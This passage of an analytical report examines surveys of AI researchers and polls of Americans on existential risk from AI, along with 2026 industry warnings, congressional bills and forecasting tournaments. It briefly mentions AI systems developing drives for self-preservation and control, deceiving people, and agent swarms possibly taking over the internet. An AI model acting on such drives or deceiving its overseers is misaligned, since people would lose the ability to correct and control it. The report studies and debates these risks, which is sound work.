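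Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, doubts that researchers who say 5% mean a much smaller number. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she argues that someone whose true guess was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the guesses are accurate. In 2022, forecasters with strong records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while a panel of AI experts put it at 3%.

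Other critics objected to the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading them. He complained that some questions required respondents to assume that someone would build a machine better than people at everything, and that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

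Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies only to the first row of the table, and the answers in the other rows are no lower. The question in the third row loosely specifies a cause, and its median was the highest. His other criticism is harder to answer. He told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts did not require them to defend their numbers, so nobody can check the reasoning behind their answers for errors.

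The critics also pointed to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy, and some suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. About 15% of those invited replied in 2023. AI Impacts offered respondents $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Grace's best evidence against such a bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so a committed minority can't have produced the result.

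But this defence has a drawback. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, and the survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this". Many of the estimates must have been first impressions. That makes them weak evidence about the size of the risk, but it supports Russell's claim that people in the field had not thought much about what success would bring.

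### The 3% who named existential risk

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who study science and technology in society at University College London, argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and conceals how uncertain they are and how much they differ. In June and July 2024 they surveyed people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words.

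The team sorted these answers into about 50 categories. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%. Asked about the overall balance, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI at least matched its risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices dominate public debate and push it towards extreme promises and threats. They want policymakers to stop speculating about future risks and work on those that already trouble the public. The survey supports part of this, because researchers' worries are far more varied than a reader of headlines about extinction would guess. But the team did not measure how much coverage each worry received. Even if they had, that would not show that a risk deserves attention in proportion to the number of researchers who name it first, because a small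 group can be right about something the majority has not examined.

A majority of respondents also thought that the technology industry had too much influence on the direction of AI research.

### How both figures can be right

The 5% median from AI Impacts and the 3% share from University College London are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will lead to extinction and a 90% chance that it will flood elections with false information could answer "5%" to the first survey and "misinformation" to the second. AI Impacts' respondents answered similarly when Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them, while a catastrophe from a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh.

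The London team's categories also lowered the 3% figure. The team put Russell's main worry in a separate category, "alignment and control", which held 4.0% of answers. An answer could go into as many as three categories, so the two may overlap, and together they cover between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers. Karanam, the team's main coder, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. Including two further categories, "advanced AI" and "disempowerment", would raise the upper limit to 10.4%, about the same as the share for malicious use.

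Combining the categories that concern advanced AI raises the share of answers expressing such fears from a very small minority to a modest one. The categories that concern how people use AI have to be combined too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Worries about what people will do with AI therefore remain much more common than fears about advanced AI.

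The questions also covered different disasters. AI Impacts asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", whatever the cause. A respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, or that a dictator would use it to stay in power forever, could reasonably include those possibilities in the 5%. The London coders would probably have put the same fears under malicious use or concentration of power. Karanam found that few people who wrote about misuse described a particular case, so it is unclear how bad an outcome they had in mind. At least one began by saying they were not thinking of runaway machines. AI Impacts says it is also unsure what its own respondents imagined, and some of them mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments.

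Both surveys have low response rates. The London team reports a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed 4,260 responses, from 4.3% of the 99,516 people it emailed, and did not pay respondents. AI Impacts had a higher response rate and tested for bias more thoroughly. Still, a low response rate does not by itself show which opinions are missing, and the differences between the questions are enough to explain most of the gap.

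### Opinions since 2024

Both surveys are too old to show what researchers think at the end of 2026. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in its 2022 survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel of experts raised its expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Even recent forecasts have proved too cautious. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one batch of the problems soon after the survey closed.

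AI Impacts carried out a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon". Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round study with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their estimates. They put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons.

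These numbers are much higher than 5% and cover a much shorter period, but "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and one very large hurricane can cause a loss of that size. Saeri and colleagues also used a selected panel rather than a cross-section of authors, so the study can't show that AI researchers in general have become more worried.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more direct sign of change, a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate while 39% chose a faster one. The 2023 question covered all AI progress over five years and did not mention stopping,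 so the wording may explain part of the difference, but only an unusually strong framing effect would explain all of it.

### How well researchers know the arguments

Russell complained in 2019 that AI researchers dismissed the risk without engaging with the case for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience to find out whether they knew that case. Two-thirds were academics and 9% worked on AI safety. Most (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstated such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. And 42% said that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

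Many respondents knew few AI safety terms. A third had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had only heard the name, and 63% said the same of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as the share who had heard of it. However, people can understand an idea without knowing its name, and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

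Participants who knew the safety concepts best also tended to be more worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about safety. The sample included several safety researchers from a fellowship that Field attended, who would be well informed and worried.

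Field also tested whether reading the arguments would change people's opinions. Each participant read one of four texts, including an extract from Russell's reply to Lanier and a news article that did not mention advanced AI. Readers found Russell's extract the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. Only about 22 people per text remained by the end, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Even so, if people were sceptical mainly because they did not know the arguments, one would expect a clear statement of them by Russell, whose textbook is the standard one in the field, to have had some visible effect.

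### What researchers believe about the public

Many researchers also attribute other people's worries about AI to misunderstanding. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", a total of 55%, compared with 59% a year earlier. Only 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". In the London survey, poor public understanding of AI was the greatest worry in 5.4% of answers, a larger share than existential risk. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much.

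Russell conceded to Lanier that many arguments for the danger of AI were poor, but he still took the risk seriously. Etzioni went further and attributed the worry itself to ignorance.

Sociologists of science call this explanation the deficit model, because it assumes that the public lacks knowledge and would worry less if experts supplied it. O'Donovan and colleagues write that scientists have often explained mistrust of new technologies this way, but that social research has shown the explanation to be flawed. Their comparison with a 2023 survey of the British public illustrates the problem. Researchers and the public chose the same top three possible harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about the benefits. Of the British respondents, 36% thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with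 fewer than 1% of researchers.

Teaching people how language models work would not settle that disagreement. A call-centre worker may understand well what a chatbot does and still expect her employer, not her, to gain from it. To change her mind, someone would have to show that she would share in the benefits. That depends on employers and governments, and computer scientists are no better placed than she is to say whether it will happen. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but the London team found no substantial difference between those in Britain and the rest.

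In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who said they had thought most about the effects of advanced AI gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome than their colleagues did. This also fits badly with the deficit model, which attributes worry to ignorance and so implies that these researchers should have been the calmest. It doesn't prove that reflection causes concern, since worried people may think about the subject more.

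Researchers are surely right that some people's fears rest on mistakes, but AI Impacts' question can't show how many, because it grouped all of "people's concerns" together. A fear of conscious robots needs a different reply from a fear of losing one's job. A researcher who thinks that most concern is confusion will tend to respond to both by explaining the technology, and will see little reason to ask the public what it wants. Of the 3,718 researchers who told the London team what worried them most, only about four (0.1%) mentioned the public's lack of a say in how AI is governed.

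## Public alarm and political dispute, 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025, two and a half years after asking for a pause, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump. The number later passed 50,000, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

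The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause that would have applied to the next large model. The newly proposed prohibition had no end date, but it covered machines that nobody had built. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A developer can't be sure before training a model whether it will meet that definition, and finding out afterwards may be too late. A workable ban therefore needs some earlier warning sign, which the one-sentence statement does not provide.

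Russell signed the call for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That accurately describes the conditions for lifting the prohibition, but it would still be a ban until someone met them, and nobody knows how long that would take.

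The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, taken in the weeks before the statement. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark turned the second figure into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, because the 95% would include people with no opinion and people who wanted fast development under light rules. The poll's own summary, Future of Life Institute (2025), gives a better idea of the result. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe.

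### Warnings from inside the companies

In 2026, warnings came increasingly from people who built the models. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Good had speculated about such a process in 1965. A month before the letter, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were already producing most of the code at major AI companies.

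On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an unsigned SmarterArticles blog post, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day and mostly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

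Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Wiener had asked for much the same in 1960. Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's call. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

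When a reporter asked Trump about extinction, he said he had no such concerns and worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI". Within a week, the heads of the leading AI companies had asked for a slower pace and the president had rejected their reason for it. In 2019 Russell had complained about researchers who would not admit there was a risk. Now many of the people building the systems admitted it, and the main disagreement was about what to do about it.

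### What people told the pollsters

Pollsters responded quickly. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

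Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported the same poll for the technology site Futurism. The headline is much stronger than the answers support. Public First asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it, and there is a majority only if those who chose "moderate" are included.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also reported that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". This result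 is more informative than most poll findings of support for regulation because respondents had to accept slower AI development as a possible consequence. They might have answered differently if the question had also mentioned China.

Many Americans were worried about AI before these events. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 adults on 23–27 October 2025, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to become too intellectually advanced for people to control. The survey began the day after the superintelligence statement, which may have influenced the answers. But in a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults that ended six days before the statement, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

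SmarterArticles wrote that September's news "did move the numbers", but Politico's 63% and the previous October's 53% came from different questions. Quinnipiac offers a cleaner comparison because it asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 55% expected more harm, and in September 53% did. People may have become more worried about extinction in particular, but the news did not visibly change their general opinion of AI.

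Another survey shows how much the results depend on the question asked. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll for the magazine The Argument in which only 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely.

| Poll | When and whom | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023; 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
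| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 adults | Whether AI will destroy humanity at some point | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, reported by Anadolu Agency | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
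| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Some of this spread is easy to explain. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully say both that she is somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival and that extinction is unlikely. She would be in the majority in both the third and last rows, although those majorities appear to contradict each other.

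The difference between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since both questions were about what was likely. The Yahoo survey listed five predictions, and the answers to two of them suggest that respondents were agreeing rather freely. While 63% thought AI was likely to become too intellectually advanced to control, 61% thought it was likely never to surpass human intelligence, so at least about a quarter of respondents must have called both predictions likely. The two are not strictly contradictory, since people could lose control of a machine less intelligent than they are, but few respondents can have had that in mind. In 2023 a quarter of Americans also told YouGov that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Such answers show that an idea sounds plausible to people, but not that they have thought it through.

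*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked different questions and finds more negative answers than positive ones in all five. All five used random samples. Roser left out polls that rely on online panels anyone can join, which excludes YouGov's. Offering a middle option makes a large difference to the percentages. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 37% chose the middle option, 52% were more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio of concerned to excited respondents was more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021, when Pew first asked the question, in slightly different words. The direction of public opinion is therefore fairly certain, but the exact percentages depend heavily on how the question is written.

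Voters can also worry about AI without making it a priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 of every 27 who thought extinction likely did not name it. SmarterArticles calls this a failure to act on a belief, and notes that only about 300 people joined what its organisers called the largest AI safety protest so far. But that protest was in London in February 2026, so its turnout can't show how Americans reacted to warnings in September. Voters may also have good reason to rank AI below the cost of food if they see no candidate who would do anything about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who mentions self-driving lorries and the film *Terminator*, then says of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

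In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Researchers surveyed by a University College London team in 2024 had answered similarly. Many of the 73% of people who fear for human survival are thinking of terrorists using AI or employers replacing them with it, but a politician who hears that figure could easily conclude that they share Stuart Russell's fear of a machine with the wrong objective.

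### How concern became partisan

For a while, AI divided Americans less than most subjects did. The Wisconsin researchers concluded from their October 2025 survey that AI was "not a polarized issue". Clearer Thinking, using data from the same month, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll conducted on 18–21 September.

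Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans trusted AI to act in the public interest. The argument about machines and objectives favours neither party, so the reversal may reflect tribalism in Russell's sense, with each side judging AI by whether it likes the president promoting it. The timing fits this explanation only partly, because Trump had been in office for nine months when the October 2025 surveys found no divide. Liberals may also have responded to evidence that conservatives did not see or did not believe.

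Some evidence supports the second explanation. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Yet respondents supported all six policies in the firm's first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People who disagree about extinction can therefore want the same rules, and campaigners who insist on proving the danger first may lose allies who already support those rules.

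The divide also varies by question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The gap was slightly wider on whether to pause development because AI was already "good enough", which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported. In the Associated Press poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, reported by Ortutay and Sanders, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Large majorities of both parties nevertheless wanted the government to keep AI under human control. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the subject.

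### What Congress had before it

A bill is easier to dispute than a general wish for safety because it has to specify who must do what, so opponents can point to a clause and explain why it would fail. By that standard, the discussion in Washington at the end of 2026 was more advanced than any that followed the earlier open letters. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table adds a fourth bill, which would go much further.

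| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties; the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
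| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits; pauses advanced development; creates a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

These bills reflect different ideas of where the danger lies. Approval before release protects the public from a model that criminals could misuse, but it does much less about a model that causes harm inside the company while staff are testing it or using it to build the next one. Evaluators working inside the company could notice that harm earlier, if they had the expertise and managers could not withhold information from them. Liability leaves the choice of safeguard to the developer, who knows the system best, and makes carelessness expensive. But no court can collect damages after a catastrophe, and a company that a smaller disaster would already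 bankrupt has little more to fear from a larger one.

The list of precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill is meant to supply the warning sign that the 2025 statement lacked. It would allow a regulator to act before anyone has built a superintelligence, but it would also cover systems that are nowhere near that level. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would "criminalize today's AI". By then Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Revising a proposal is one sign of deliberation, though it is unclear whether criticism prompted this change. If models already write most of the code at AI companies, the narrower ban would have to distinguish help with programming from self-improvement, which is difficult because the first could turn into the second with no obvious transition.

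In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) gives his own list of what a law should contain. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government able to block risky training. He also proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

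In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) adds that Anthropic had adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 and 60 days fits Anthropic's statement to investors that it would not slow down unless its rivals did. The results of the safety work would be needed to judge how much a company can do in two weeks, and they would make a better subject for a hearing than Amodei's sincerity.

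None of the bills had become law by early December. In June Amodei had compared legislators to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so they would not have applied until the middle of 2028 even if Congress had passed it that week. On Amodei's worst estimate, agents might be able to take over the internet well before then. Companies go on training models while Congress deliberates, although slow legislation has advantages when lawmakers do not understand a subject, and a rushed law could fix the wrong standard in place for years.

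### Motives, money and a lawsuit

Much of the opposition to Amodei's plan concerned his motives. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei had anticipated this accusation in his September essay.

Sacks has a point about risk assessments and outside tests, which burden start-ups more than large companies, as Schneier and Sanders had argued of other AI rules in 2023. That would not apply if the law covered only companies that already spend enormous sums on training. The waiting period, however, would probably help smaller rivals, because it slows any company with a much stronger model and gives the others time to catch up. Anthropic was among the leaders in November 2026, so it would be strange for it to invent this clause for its own advantage. Parekh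 notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. A single morning's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt the company much.

"Regulatory capture" is also a convenient phrase because it lets critics reject a proposal without discussing whether it would work. Supporters of regulation can do the same by saying that opponents are protecting their investments, which is often true but doesn't show whether the proposal would work.

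The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a network of political committees that would spend more than $100 million on candidates who favoured light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, and the Future of Life Institute began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Political advertising can tell voters that a bill exists, but it is meant to win seats, so it leaves out the other side's best argument. According to Parekh, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The spending did not prevent that, though many other things affect an election.

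The calls to slow down also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slower pace by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Customers can reasonably be suspicious when competitors all call for restraint at once. But the leaders made their case in public and asked for government involvement, which cartels usually avoid.

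Whatever a court decides, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to stop executives from discussing safety with one another, or even from agreeing in public. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for these talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A statute would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement. If Jones is right about the structure of the race between companies, the race also requires outside enforcement, which a statute would provide.

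Public attention to AI in 2026 led to some deliberation, mostly among people who write bills or essays professionally. Sponsors proposed specific clauses, critics identified specific faults, and at least one sponsor narrowed his aim. Most of the public debate, however, was about who was sincere, who would profit, and whether America or China would win.

### Whether the alarm is about the right thing

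Some critics object to the subject of the debate rather than its tone. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute dismissed *Terminator* scenarios in September as a large distraction from real issues, according to SmarterArticles. Critics made the same objection in 2023. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) make an objection that is harder to answer, because they accept much of what the alarmed side believes. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they disagree that any of this must lead to a superintelligence that remakes society in a short time.

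Their main reason is that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes. For example, a hospital that bought a program that reads scans better than its radiologists would still have to test it on its own patients, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade its doctors to rely on it. A program twice as accurate would not halve the time this takes. On this view, rising test scores are a poor guide to when people will feel the consequences.

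They add that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A computer can check a proof or run a program against a set of tests, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. It is harder to check whether a company has chosen the right strategy or a ministry the right policy. AI research includes both kinds of task, since it is easier to verify that an experiment ran correctly than that it was the right use of a month of computing. If the gap persists, automation could greatly speed up the verifiable work while people still limit the pace of the open-ended work.

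Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan therefore want institutional reform, and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, whoever or whatever causes it. A power company that can run its grid by hand for a week is better protected from criminals, hostile states and rogue AI agents, and its managers need not decide which is most likely. This is a practical advantage over proposals that depend on a forecast. Like Russell, Kapoor and his colleagues complain of neglect, but they would put the missing effort somewhere else.

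The argument is weakest for harms that don't depend on adoption. The hospital can take its time over a new program, but an agent could break into its computers in the meantime. Resilience would help, provided that defences improve as fast as attacks. The danger Russell describes grows as people hand over more decisions, so slow adoption only delays it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan may still be right that there is more time than Amodei thinks. The disagreement can be partly tested, for instance by watching whether AI systems begin to choose research directions well, or whether organisations start to hand authority to agents faster than they did to earlier technologies.

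### Whether it falls short

Others thought even the September alarm had led to too little. According to Veiga, two former Anthropic researchers complained that the existential threats from AI "were receiving too little attention". Russell had written nearly the same thing in 2019, but by the time of the researchers' complaint, a majority of Americans were telling pollsters they were worried.

Bengio went further on 8 October in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He had signed the letters of 2015 and 2023, and in the press release for the 2025 statement he said the public needed a much stronger say in decisions about its future. This time he appealed to individual employees, who can act without waiting for Congress or a rival company.

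The recommendation is hard to assess. Employees who care about safety do research that few outsiders could do, and their presence may stop some bad decisions. If they all left, the companies would probably carry on with people who worried less. But their work also helps make products that fund the next model, and their reputation may reassure politicians who would otherwise act. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and said publicly that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that an employee can warn people without resigning, although it took Coxon's resignation to prompt him.

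The public apparently supports going further than Congress has. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Those who answered "slow down" have not said how much slower, for how long, or what they would give up for it, and few politicians have asked them so far. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency", as Newsweek reported, and again asked for a pause and a ban.

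## Proposals for better discussion, and what trials of them found

The polls of September 2026 showed how many Americans were worried about AI, but not which arguments they had heard. Russell proposed improving the debate by changing its subject from whether to worry to how to design safe machines. Others have tried to change how the debate works, and some measured the results.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

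In an ordinary public debate, people lose nothing by ignoring the other side's best argument. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to correct this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, along with 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead). Participants wrote probabilities and their reasons for them, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid bonuses to people whose reasons persuaded others.

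Accurate forecasts about 2100 are harder to reward because nobody can check them in time to pay the winner. The institute therefore also paid people for predicting what other participants would say. Someone who understands the other side should be good at this even if she disagrees with them. But the method rewards knowing the crowd's opinion, which may be wrong.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

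Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little fear of being proved wrong about the distant future. As evidence, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. But someone who had weighed the evidence and concluded that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

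Some participants blamed the format. One commented that comment threads were inadequate for such complex subjects and that he had wanted to set up calls. A superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central ones mattered most. According to another comment, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading risk.

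The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. The organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Someone can think extinction from AI very unlikely and still think the next researcher would do more good there than on a risk that already gets more attention. Russell's complaint is about how much effort people make, so on that point the tournament's sceptics were closer to him than their forecasts suggest.

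The institute later scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four tests of that progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so it can't yet be used to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

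Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explained only part of the disagreement. When the tournament's organisers asked superforecasters to assume that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%.

### Pairing sceptics with worried experts

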